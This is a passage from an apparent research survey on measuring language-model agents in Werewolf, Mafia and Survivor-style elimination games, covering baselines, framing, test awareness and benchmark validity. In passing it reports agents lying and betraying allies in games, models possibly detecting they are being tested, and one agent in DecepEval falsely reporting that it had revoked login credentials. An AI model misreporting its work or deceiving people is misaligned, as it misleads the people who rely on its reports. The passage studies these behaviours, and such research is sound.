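| Survivor | ballots for the player voted out | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| Dead Last | finals that end in an agreed split | 40% | 2% | not given |

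When Werewolf was played without discussion, the seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time because it could act on its own inspections. The other villagers did no better than chance. Removing discussion had less effect in Resistance, probably because players could still learn from the proposed teams, the votes and the mission results.

Removing discussion also removes the reasoning that a model writes out as it speaks, and that reasoning might improve its vote even if no other agent reads it. He et al. tested this in Werewolf by replacing each speech with a private reasoning turn. The werewolves won 69% of these games, compared with 73% of games with neither speeches nor private reasoning. With 270 games per condition, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

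The differences were larger for GPT-5-mini's villagers, who won 96% of their games with discussion, 30% without it and 22% with private reasoning. Each figure should come from 27 games, which would mean 26, 8 and 6 wins. The last two are too close to show that private reasoning did harm, but both are far below 26. He and colleagues conclude that the benefit of discussion comes from what the other players say, and the evidence for this is strong in Werewolf.

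Most of the difference between the models' Werewolf ratings also depends on discussion. Without discussion, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 725 to 232 Elo points, although the models stayed in nearly the same order.

### Facts, coordination and persuasion

The experiment shows that talk changes votes and results, but it doesn't show that agents persuade one another. In Werewolf, a villager may just act on the seer's finding, which takes some trust but not a good argument. One could measure the difference by adding a version in which nobody speaks and the program publishes the seer's findings. If the other villagers' accuracy returned to 53%, the discussion probably helped mainly by passing on facts.

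In Dead Last, talk may mainly help the finalists choose among several similar splits, because 100 points don't divide equally by three. If splits must be in whole points, finalists who all want an equal split still have to agree on who gets the extra point. If each picked a finalist at random, their proposals would match only one time in nine, and if each picked itself, they would never match. The fall from 40% to 2% is therefore weak evidence that silent agents are greedier. Repeating the test with a prize of 99 points would show how much of the fall comes from the extra point.

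Survivor is the closest of the four to an ordinary elimination game. Even when the agents could not speak, their votes were slightly more concentrated than random votes would be. They may have reacted to the same earlier votes, or they may share a simple habit, such as choosing the first name on the list. Shuffling the list separately for each voter would test whether the order of names matters.

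The experiment also silences everyone at once, so it measures only the net effect of talk. Lying might help werewolves a lot, but the experiment would not show this if honest talk helped villagers even more. Silencing only the werewolves would give them away. A researcher could instead have the werewolves' speeches written by a copy of the model that has been told it is a villager, and compare those games with normal ones.

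### Matching a random baseline to the rules

A control run compares two versions of a game played by language models. A random baseline compares the models with players who ignore everything they hear. The baseline's value depends on the voting rule. For example, suppose four players are left and each votes at random for one of the other three.

| Rule | Rounds in which someone leaves | Share of ballots for the player who leaves |
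|---|---|---|
| Most votes, with ties broken at random | 100% | 51% |
| Most votes, with nobody leaving after a tie | 74% | 55% |
| More than half of the votes | 15% | 75% |

All three rows describe the same random voters. If 65% of a model's ballots went to the player who left, the model would look coordinated under the first rule and disorganised under the third. The share is high even for random voters because the player with the most votes is the one who leaves. For this reason, He and colleagues simulated the baseline for Survivor.

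The baseline also has to match what the researcher counts. On the first day of six-player Werewolf, a villager who votes at random picks a werewolf 40% of the time. If all six players vote at random, they eliminate a werewolf only 33% of the time, because the werewolves vote too.

In the games where players compete individually, He and colleagues gave one seat to their scripted random player and the rest to language models. Seating one model with only random players would have removed the bargaining and bloc votes they wanted to test. The median model rated 205 Elo points above the random player in hidden-role games but only 10 points above it in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, where random play is hard to beat. The 121-point lead in the elimination games falls between these. These gaps depend on how the random player chooses among legal moves, so they don't measure social skill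 on an absolute scale.

### Speaking at once or in turn

Most speakers in Agent Island have already heard another player speak. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, tested whether hearing others first matters in Mafia. They used groups of 8 to 100 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the "broadcast" version, every player writes a statement before seeing anyone else's. In the turn-taking version, players speak in a circle from a random starting point. In the silent version, they only vote. The versions generally used the same role assignments, and after each game agents wrote strategy notes for the next one.

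If the vote ignores roles, the chance of removing a mafia member equals the mafia's share of the living players. Huang and Xiao measure how far a group departs from this with a number they call the tilt, θ:

log-odds of removing a mafia member = log-odds of the mafia's share + θ

A positive tilt means the group finds the mafia more often than it would by chance. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the tilt was 0.62 higher with broadcast than with silence, which multiplies the odds of removing a mafia member at each vote by about 1.9. The advantage builds up over many votes, and the citizens won 70% of games with broadcast and 29% with silence.

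Broadcast did better than silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size. Turn-taking did worse than broadcast in seven of them and better than silence in only three. The agents voted together about as often under turn-taking as under broadcast, but they chose much worse targets when they spoke in turn.

| | Broadcast | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which one player received at least 75% of ballots | 13.3% | 13.8% |
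| Accuracy of those votes, relative to chance | 2.53 times | 1.08 times |
| Later statements that name the first speaker | 18% | 49% |
| How often the first speaker is voted out, relative to chance | 1.00 times | 1.66 times |

(Under broadcast, the "first speaker" is only the first player in the program's list.)

A large bloc is therefore poor evidence that its members know something. One possible reason appears in the first games, before the agents had any notes. With broadcast, 91% of citizens announced that they were citizens and only 30% of the mafia did, so silence about one's role was a clue. The first vote removed a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected by chance. With turn-taking, mafia members copied the claim. Only 2% said they were citizens when nobody before them had, compared with 39% after three others had. The first vote removed a mafia member in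 one of the 23 turn-taking games.

Part of the early benefit of talk thus came from this model's habit of announcing its role when playing a citizen. Within two or three games, the share of citizens who did so had fallen to 21%, and it later settled at 13%. First-day accuracy fell almost to chance. Broadcast still beat silence over the whole series of games, but a short experiment would have overstated how much talk helps on the first day.

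In six of the nine combinations, silent groups found the mafia less often than random voting would. Huang and Xiao suggest that this was because the mafia coordinated through the published voting record and chose their night victims well. A researcher who compared talking groups only with random voting would have underestimated the effect of talk in these games.

More talk didn't always help: in groups of 70, agents who read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones. All of these results come from one model with its extended reasoning switched off, so other models may respond differently. The finding about first speakers would be easy to check in Agent Island, because its logs record who spoke first and who left.

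### The same claim in different words

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* separates the wording of a speech from its content. Its agents first write each move as a formal statement, so a program can reword the ordinary-language version and check that the accusation, target and reasons remain. The researchers saved 30 games of Werewolf at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one speaker's words changed, making 4,335 replays in total.

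In one experiment, the speaker used either simpler or more varied English. The difference was clear to human readers, who ranked the simplest and richest versions correctly in every pair. Both versions changed the other players' votes about 4 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did. Neither effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so both may be noise. Agents' trust in the speaker, scored from 1 to 10, changed by no more than about 0.03 points.

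In the other experiment, the speaker was either blunt or friendly. The friendly version of one accusation began, "let's stick together on this one". Tone had no clear effect on votes or trust. The researchers left out indirect hints because an accusation rewritten as a hint usually lost its meaning. In a blind check, both readers judged that the meaning had survived in only 8% of those rewrites.

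The results suggest that these agents respond much more to what a speaker claims than to how the speaker phrases it. Persuasion may still matter, because a persuasive player may win by choosing a better target or reason, and the experiment kept both fixed. The study covers only DeepSeek's chat model and effects within a single day. A friendly manner might matter more in an elimination game, where players choose partners and ask a jury for votes.

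### Are the agents acting out a television show?

*Survivor* inspired Murphy's Agent Island, and language models' training data presumably includes many accounts of the programme. An agent that breaks a pact may be imitating the show's contestants, whether or not betrayal improves the agent's chances. It may also detect that it is being tested and do what the researchers appear to want. In either case, its behaviour should change when the setting looks less like a show or a test, even if the rules and prizes stay the same.

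#### Neutral wording and different themes

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) contains an expulsion game with very plain wording. Agents take part in a "collective-decision procedure" and each round name another agent "to remove from the system", with no island or jury. The prompt still includes instructions on how to "WIN the game", so a stricter test would remove that phrase too. The prompt also has a slot for a phrase about the agent's identity, so researchers can change that phrase alone.

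Rewording a game to test the effect of language can accidentally change more than one thing. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) prints two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both lose if both defect. One version offers "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The payoffs are identical, but the second version also omits the game's name. If the two versions produced different behaviour, either the moral language or the missing name could be the reason. A third version with neutral labels and no name would separate these explanations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should run checks of this kind before they draw conclusions.

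Evidence from other games suggests that framing often affects behaviour, but not always in the same direction. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of choices that were best for the group fell by 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. With the story removed altogether, most models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By contrast, GPT-4o attacked less often when Masumori and Ikegami called their survival simulation a game.

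*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found little change when it presented a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, as a community project. A Llama model contributed 94% of its money in both versions, but the community version was run only once. But in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), translation did make a difference, as cooperation in a similar game often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English.

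None of the last three studies lets players expel anyone, so they can't show how much *Survivor* contributes to betrayal in Agent Island. A direct test would run Agent Island with its current prompt, with neutral wording and with an unrelated theme, such as a committee choosing among proposals. LieCraft's results across ten themes show why one alternative isn't enough. To detect a fall in the betrayal rate from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 promises per version, and more if promises within a game tend to succeed or fail together. A strong model might still recognise the format, so researchers could also copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the model what the game reminds it of.

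#### Removing the instruction to win

An instruction to win gives an agent a reason to betray its allies, so another version of the game should describe the rules without setting a goal. If betrayals then became rare, the original result would mostly show that agents follow instructions. Masumori and Ikegami set no goal in their simulation and still saw attacks from three models, so agents don't always need an instruction to win before they attack.

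Researchers can vary permission to lie separately from other instructions. In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents' actions differed from what they had announced 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. Permission therefore can't explain all of the mismatches, though the 44% probably includes agents that changed their minds. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents also deceived by default. Permission made their bids more deceptive without helping them win, so at least some deception seems to follow from the prompt rather than good strategy.

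#### Giving agents something to lose

Points may mean nothing to a language model. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a number in a prompt is a real stake only if it carries over and limits what the agent can do later. It also argues that the model may have interests as an assistant, such as being helpful, but doesn't have the interests of the fisher it plays.

By this standard, an eliminated player in Agent Island loses very little. A designer could let players carry points over between games and spend them on private conversations, but an agent might then behave differently just because it has to track a balance. *Same Method, Different Task* proposes a control in which the agent sees the same calculations but the balance has no effect. Comparing the two versions would show whether agents respond to consequences, but not whether they care about them.

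One objection is that people also exploit one another in experiments with trivial stakes. *Same Method, Different Task* replies that people bring stakes from their lives outside the experiment. This may explain why small prizes are enough for people, but it doesn't show that agents would betray less if their points mattered, and they might betray more.

#### Checking reasons and test awareness

Murphy's agents give reasons for their votes, which researchers can search for references to television or an audience. But a stated reason may not be the real one. In *HarvestBench* (2026), where agents deliver crops and can run over animals on the way, a DeepSeek model argued that killing an animal was acceptable because "it's a game", yet it hit only 2.4% of the animals. Another model promised to put "real-world moral consideration" ahead of efficiency and killed 38.7%.

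A better check is to change the fact that an agent gives as its reason and see whether its vote changes. In round 3 of the published Agent Island game, FDDZ voted for ZJLW based on a mistake about ZJLW's earlier vote. Researchers could restart that round with a correct voting record in FDDZ's memory. If FDDZ still voted for ZJLW in most replays, the mistake probably didn't decide its vote.

Test awareness is difficult to detect in a game because the prompt usually describes the situation as a game. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses GPT-5 to look for signs that a model suspects a test, such as the words "roleplay" and "simulation". In Agent Island, this method would probably flag agents that were only describing their situation. A keyword search in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) had a similar problem, as most matches from its broader word list referred to ordinary parts of the task.

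*Trilemma* (2026) uses a more suitable definition for its simulated workplace. Its judges look for reasoning in which the model treats the situation as staged for observation, such as by mentioning a grader or what "they want to see". A remark about a simulated clock isn't enough. The method still misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

Researchers can test whether awareness of being evaluated changes behaviour by telling some agents outright that they are in an evaluation, rather than relying on what the models write. *HarvestBench* did this and also ran a version that told models their treatment of animals would count towards their score. It concluded overall that test awareness probably doesn't explain which models spare animals. That finding may not apply to betrayal, which a model may regard as part of the game.

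### Role-play outside games

Defenders of these games can reply that deployed models play roles too. He et al. point out that people already use them as mediators, companions, persuaders and negotiators. If a company tells an agent to act as a tough negotiator and the agent lies to a supplier, the supplier loses money even if the agent was only playing a part. Agents also deceive outside games. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents doing tasks such as cybersecurity work deceived more often when the conditions encouraged it. One agent reported that it had finished revoking login credentials when it hadn't.

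This reply works only if the deployed role resembles the one in the game. A contestant on *Survivor* is supposed to turn on allies eventually, while a company usually wants its purchasing agent to keep agreements. A model that plays the first role well may play the second equally well and keep its agreements reliably. The reply is also a weaker answer to the concern about test awareness, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave differently when it believes it is dealing with a real supplier. *DecepEval* can't settle this because its tasks are also tests.

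A designer could test the effect of the role by keeping Agent Island's rules but casting the players as department heads who drop one department's proposal each round. The designer would tell players to win at any cost in half of the games and to represent their departments honestly in the other half. If agents broke avoidable promises equally often in both sets of games, it would be hard to attribute the betrayals to a role that calls for them.

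## Comparing game results with other benchmarks

A model that wins elimination games may have good social skills, or it may just be better than its opponents at most things. Researchers can try to tell which by giving the same models other tests. A rating of social skill should rank the models in much the same order as other tests of social skill, and should agree less with tests of something else, such as knowledge of physics. Psychologists call these two properties convergent and discriminant validity.

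Designers of language-model benchmarks often don't compare them with similar benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others of a similar kind, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How to validate a game score

The check has five steps:

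1. Name the trait that the game is supposed to measure. Before running anything, list the tests that should agree with the game score and those that should not.
2. Run the same versions of the same models on every test, with the same settings.
3. Measure the reliability of each test, for example by comparing two random halves of its data.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the game score and each test, with a confidence interval. A value of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders.
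5. Test whether the correlations that should be high really are higher than those that should be low.

Researchers need to make their predictions in advance because a surprising correlation is easy to explain afterwards. They also need to match the model's settings across the tests being compared, which is easy to overlook. He et al., for example, took most of their general-knowledge scores from published results but ran the games themselves, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off. If a published score was obtained with that mode on, it measured a different configuration of the model from the one that played the games.

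### Ten models on six other tests

He and colleagues compared their game ratings with results on six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM use multiple-choice questions about stories and conversations to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognises when sharing private information would be inappropriate.

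| Game rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 competitive games | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Simple matrix games | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Elimination games (own calculation) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

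The overall and hidden-role ratings agree well with the tests of knowledge and theory of mind, but only weakly with the privacy tests. The overall rating probably agrees more closely with ToMBench than with PrivacyLens (p is about 0.03 on an approximate test).

The two economic games, bargaining and card trading, have little relation to most of the tests. Their correlation of 0.61 with PrivacyLens stands out, but He and colleagues report 24 such correlations. Even if none reflected a real relationship, about one or two would be at least that far from zero by chance.

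Hidden-role game results correlate highly with theory-of-mind tests, but agreement with ToMBench is weak evidence that the games measure social reasoning in particular. In the published scores, ToMBench ranks the ten models more like MMLU-Pro (0.83) than like FANToM (0.73), another theory-of-mind test.

The weak correlations with the privacy tests are also hard to interpret, because the two tests are negatively correlated with each other (−0.41). The three Gemma models rank in the top three on PrivacyLens and the bottom three on ConfAIde. Given this negative correlation, no rating could have a correlation above about 0.54 with both tests.

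The Gemma result also shows that the ten models are not independent. They come from three families, so a quirk of one family can shift three or four of the ten data points together.

### The missing row for elimination games

The main comparison by He and colleagues has no row for Survivor and Dead Last, a significant gap for anyone interested in alliances and votes. The last row of the table gives the missing correlations, calculated from the ratings for these games and the models' scores on the other tests, both listed in their appendix.

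Results from these games appear to agree even more closely with general-knowledge and ToMBench scores than results from the hidden-role games do, but two calculations show why these figures need caution.

A correlation between game results and another benchmark has a wide confidence interval when few models are compared. For example, if the correlation is 0.85, the usual method takes its inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is 1.256. With *n* models, the 95% interval on that scale extends 1.96/√(*n* − 3) in each direction, or 0.741 for ten models. Converting the ends back gives an interval from 0.47 to 0.96, so the true correlation could easily be moderate. The method is approximate for rank correlations, and their true interval is probably a little wider.

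The other calculation estimates how much noise in the ratings lowers the observed correlation between two tests. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. The elimination ratings have a reliability of 0.55, so even if they measured exactly the same thing as a perfectly reliable test, the expected correlation would be √0.55, or about 0.74.

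Three of the six correlations for elimination games are above that cap. The cap applies to the average over many repeats of the study, so a single study can exceed it by luck. With an expected value of 0.74 and ten models, results up to about 0.93 would be unsurprising. The correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 fall within that range, and 0.95 is slightly above it. The estimate of 0.55 may also be too low. The three results do not confirm one another, because they all use the same elimination ranking, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA rank the models almost identically. The true correlations are probably weaker than those in the table.

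About 1,800 elimination games would raise the ratings' reliability to 0.90 and the cap on the correlation to 0.95. With 49 models, the number in Murphy's Agent Island ranking, the interval around a correlation of 0.85 would narrow to between 0.75 and 0.91. Murphy's ranking would therefore be a good place to repeat the comparison, after excluding models with only a few games.

### Keeping secrets

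Other measures from the same games can show different patterns from the ratings. He et al. measured how well models keep a secret in two of the hidden-role games. In Chameleon, they counted how often the players who know the secret word keep it out of their one-word clues. In Spyfall, where everyone except the spy knows a location, they counted how often the non-spies avoid naming it in public.

| Measure | FANToM | PrivacyLens | MMLU-Pro and GPQA |
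|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon clues | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Spyfall discussion | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| Judge's score for secrecy, six games | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.09 to 0.10 |

(The range in the first two rows covers both games.) Secret keeping correlates more strongly with theory of mind and privacy than with general knowledge, which is closer to the pattern a researcher would hope for. The evidence is only suggestive, because comparing the FANToM and general-knowledge correlations for Chameleon gives a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.14, depending on which general-knowledge figure is used.

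ConfAIde doesn't fit the pattern. Its correlations with the three measures are −0.32, 0.09 and −0.56. He and colleagues found a plausible reason in ConfAIde's scoring, which counts an answer as a leak whenever it names the person whose secret is at stake. The two larger Gemma models often name that person outside their proposed reply, while explaining how they protected him or her. When the researchers scored only the proposed reply, the correlations became 0.37, 0.73 and 0.19.

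The new ConfAIde scoring seems fairer, but the researchers chose it after seeing a result that didn't match the game results. They might not have looked for a flaw in ConfAIde if the two had matched from the start. A new set of models would be a better test of the corrected score.

The Chameleon result also depends on what counts as keeping a secret. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, so they scored perfectly. But in the later discussion they named the word in 70% and 96% of games, respectively, usually while explaining how the clues fitted it. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the word, and it guessed correctly 63% of the time when someone had already named the word, compared with 15% otherwise. A measure that included the discussion would rank the models differently and might not correlate with FANToM.

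The prompt may be partly responsible for these leaks, because it doesn't tell players that the Chameleon can read their messages. Some players could have leaked information because they misunderstood the game, not because they have a poor grasp of privacy.

### General ability as a rival explanation

Large models tend to beat small ones on almost every test. If researchers compare models of very different sizes, an elimination game will correlate with tests of physics, grammar and theory of mind whether or not it measures the same abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined this problem in a large set of benchmark results. Statistical methods borrowed from research on human intelligence yielded one dominant factor behind the scores, which appeared to be little more than model size.

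The same thing may be happening here. Seven of the ten models have published sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Among those seven, the rank correlation between size and elimination rating is 0.93, so ranking them by size gives almost the same order as ranking them by rating.

Researchers can adjust for general ability by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how two measures would be related among models with the same score on a third. If *r* is the correlation between the game and the test, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with a measure of general ability, the formula is:

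(*r* − *ab*)/√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Adjusting for MMLU-Pro scores lowers the correlation between elimination-game results and FANToM scores from 0.69 to about 0.5, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.87. That interval includes both no relationship and a strong one. The correlation with ToMBench falls less, from 0.95 to about 0.86, so MMLU-Pro scores don't account for all of that agreement.

MMLU-Pro is an imperfect measure of general ability, so adjusting for it removes only part of the effect of general ability. The remaining correlation between elimination-game results and ToMBench scores isn't necessarily due to social skill. For instance, the ability to follow long instructions could help a model in both tests without raising its MMLU-Pro score much.

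Kearns proposes a more thorough adjustment, using a statistical model in which a language model's size influences a set of underlying capabilities, which in turn influence its test scores. The method also allows for measurement error in each score. It fitted the benchmark data better than the standard factor method and removed the dominant size factor. It also predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than methods based on scaling laws, which forecast performance from model size. Applying it to elimination games would require many more than ten language models. Companies also often keep the sizes of their models secret, so researchers would need a substitute, such as an average over many general tests.

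A simpler option is to compare models of similar size, such as Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which both have about 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B has the higher elimination rating, 992 to 963, and also scores higher on MMLU-Pro and ToMBench, while Gemma3-4B scores higher on FANToM. One pair is too few to settle whether social reasoning predicts success in the game among models of similar size, but twenty such pairs would show it either way.

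### Why winning at Public Goods isn't cooperation

The study by He and colleagues includes a four-player Public Goods game, in which the program multiplies the shared pot and divides it equally. Comparing its results with the elimination ratings may help show whether models that succeed in elimination games are also good at sharing. The rank correlation between those ratings and the models' Public Goods win rates, listed in the appendix, works out at 0.63. With ten models, the uncertainty interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.9.

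Given the scoring, this more naturally suggests that good alliance players are uncooperative. Suppose each player starts with 10 units and the program doubles the pot. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and each player receives 15. The contributors finish with 15 units and the free rider with 25.

The win rate measures how often a model outscored another player, so the free rider wins all three of its comparisons. If all four players had contributed everything, each would have finished with 20 units, the best result for the group, but all four would have a win rate of zero because they tied.

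Gemma3-4B had a win rate of zero. Under the usual rules, it must have contributed at least as much as every other player in all of its games. GPT-5-mini, the best elimination player, had the highest win rate, at 69%, so it usually contributed less than the other players in its games. If the correlation is real, successful elimination players may tend to give less than others. The correlation could also reflect general ability, since a stronger model is more likely to notice that free riding wins.

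He and colleagues state that these rates describe relative results, not how often a group succeeded together. The measure to compare with alliances is the share of its money each model contributed, which the game records should contain.

### Scoring by the rules and scoring by a judge

In a study by He and colleagues, a model judge's scores showed 92.5% agreement with the game results, but this may not mean that the judge and the rules measure the same thing. The judge read the whole transcript, including the outcome, and one of its seven scores was for achieving the player's goal, which it could award by reading who had won.

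Without that score, agreement fell to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 81% may still be too high, because the judge knew who had won when it rated believability, relationships and everything else. People tend to credit winners with good judgement, and a language model may do the same.

The judge's scores, averaged over all games, rank the ten models almost exactly as the competitive ratings do (0.98, or 0.95 without the score for achieving goals). But averages over so many games would agree closely even if the judge only generally preferred larger models' writing. Testing whether the judge can recognise good play therefore requires a comparison within a single game.

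A fair version would show the judge a transcript that stops before the result. In an elimination game, the transcript would have to stop before the first vote, because the list of speakers in later rounds reveals who has survived. If the judge's scores for the opening speeches predicted who would reach the final, they would reflect something about the play itself.

### Wins that come from other players' mistakes

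*MINDGAMES* describes a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The agents played Codenames, Secret Mafia, a troop-allocation game called Colonel Blotto and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with discussion. The rules decided every result, but many agents made illegal moves, and the games handled those moves differently.

| Game | Final-stage games with an error | What happens after an illegal move |
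|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | the program replaces it with "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | one retry, then the player forfeits |
| Codenames | 38.6% | the game ends at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | usually corrected; a repeated error is fatal |

Errors make the Secret Mafia ranking hard to trust, because a high rank mostly shows that an agent could keep playing while others failed. The best agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. Opponents' forfeits ended 61 of those games. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than 3 turns on average instead of the usual 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or persuasion.

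*MINDGAMES* proposes that readers treat the ranking as a measure of robustness rather than strategy if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failure comes before half the expected length of the game.

The rule would be a useful addition to reports on elimination games because small error rates add up over a game. If agents give 30 replies in a game and 2% of replies are unusable, about 45% of games will contain at least one error. In the games run by He and colleagues, a bad reply in a vote counts as an abstention, so the game continues and the error probably does less damage. They report errors per reply, but the share of affected games would be more informative.

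Ideally, researchers would also rate the agents using only error-free games and check whether their ranking changes, but the top Secret Mafia agent played only one such game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results appear free of errors partly because the program records cooperation when an agent can't write a valid move. A comparison of these results with loyalty in an elimination game should check the agents' original replies, which the published data include, and leave out the moves that the program supplied.

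### Comparison tests for alliances, scarcity and votes

A rating from an elimination game combines several traits, so one set of comparison tests isn't enough. The table lists proposed tests for three claims researchers might want to make about a model.

| Claim | Measure in the game | Should agree with | Should agree less with |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its alliances | avoidable promises kept, corrected for chance | keeping a promise to cooperate in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma; returning chips in So Long Sucker | general knowledge; accuracy in finding werewolves |
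| It shows restraint when food is scarce | few expulsions beyond the number needed | modest catches in GovSim; contributions in Public Goods | skill at calculating a sustainable catch; elimination rating |
| It persuades others how to vote | change in their private voting intentions after it speaks | the same change in Mafia | length of its speeches; its record of keeping promises |

The calculation test in the second row serves as both a comparison and a control, because a miscalculation can look like greed. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such secondary skills separately, so that a model doesn't lose marks for the wrong reason. They also suggest testing reply formats on their own and allowing retries in the main test.

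Comparison tests should differ from the elimination game in their prompts as well as their rules. If every prompt tells the agent to win, the results may agree only because some models follow that instruction more closely than others. At least one comparison test for each claim should omit the instruction.

Researchers should then measure loyalty and persuasion in both Survivor and Mafia-style games where the rules allow it, and compare how each trait correlates across games with how the two traits correlate within one game. Suppose loyalty in Survivor correlates at 0.6 with loyalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 0.2 with persuasiveness in Survivor. This would suggest that loyalty is a trait that models carry between games. If the figures were reversed, the loyalty score would mostly reflect something specific to Survivor, such as how well each model understands the game.

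Ten models are too few to compare game results reliably with another benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers need about 29 models. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.4, and the number needed rises to about 47. Several versions of one model shouldn't count as separate cases, so researchers should resample whole model families when they calculate confidence intervals. The sample should also include several models of similar strength, and the general-knowledge test has to be hard enough to separate them.

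*MINDGAMES* already provides part of this set. Its organisers published a fixed group of opponents and a schedule of 198 games for testing a new agent, including 36 of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 96 of Secret Mafia. The results list both the agent's errors and its opponents'. However, the opponents all run on open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might beat them almost every time and get similar scores. To compare those models, researchers would need to keep the schedule and replace the opponents.

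## Comparing game results with human play and with behaviour outside games

A game score may agree with other benchmarks even if agents play very differently from people or behave differently outside the game. A model that plays like a *Survivor* contestant may still keep its agreements when deployed, while one that gives stilted, unhuman speeches may break promises as often when deployed as in the game. Researchers who use agents as stand-ins for human groups need evidence that the agents play like people, and those who want to predict what deployed agents will do need evidence from outside games.

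### Choosing as skilled players did

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with contestants on *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf competition. Its dataset records every speech, vote and role in more than 80 games by 48 players. The paper also reports 32.4 million tokens of speech from just over 100 hours of video, but this is probably wrong, since it would mean about 90 tokens a second.

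The researchers take decisive moments from each game and treat the choice made by the winning side's most valuable player as the correct answer. In the speech test, a model reads the public record and picks one of nine strategies. The questions cover inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, persuading others and weighing alternatives. In the vote test, the model names a player to eliminate and scores a point if the most valuable player voted for the same person. In a third task, the model identifies the players on the other side, and the program checks its answers against the actual roles.

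| Model | Speech test | Same vote as the winner | Identifying opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemma3-27B | 36% | 51% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 36% | 50% |

Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's speech score as close to random, but random guessing among nine options would score only 11%.

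Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on the speech test is suspect because the researchers used the same model to write the questions and the wrong options. It may be better at rejecting wrong answers that it wrote. It came second of the fifteen models on votes and fifth at identifying opponents, two tasks where it had no such advantage.

The vote test also seems very small. All fifteen vote scores are multiples of 1/165, as they would be if each model answered 33 questions five times. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp leads Gemini by fewer than two votes.

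### Whether the winners chose well

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a player who makes poor decisions can still win because of strong teammates. Using only the most valuable player's choices reduces this problem, but the game's result may have influenced who was picked as most valuable.

Winning is also weak evidence that any single choice was good. Suppose a side wins 55% of the time after a good choice and 45% of the time after a poor one, and skilled players choose well 70% of the time. Then 74% of the winners' choices are good. An answer key based on winners' choices is therefore only slightly more accurate than the players as a whole.

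The human player may also have known something that the model doesn't. In one published question, the correct answer is for a werewolf to publicly point out two targets, as a hint that a partner should sacrifice itself. The explanation depends on this werewolf's special power to kill twice a night once its partners are gone. According to Song and colleagues, the prompts contain only public information, not hidden roles. If they also leave out the player's own role, a model could reason well and still get this question wrong.

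Researchers could test the answer key with the same dataset. Because they know every role, they can compare how often the winners voted for an opponent with how often the best players on the losing side did. They would have to analyse werewolves separately, since a werewolf may vote against a partner on purpose. For the speech questions, they could ask expert players to choose among the nine options without telling them who won.

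The experts' answers would also provide a human score, which the main results lack. If skilled players agreed with the answer key only 70% of the time, Gemini's 72% would be about as good. Even then, choosing a strategy from a list wouldn't show that a model could come up with it or carry it out in its own words.

### Avalon with human opponents

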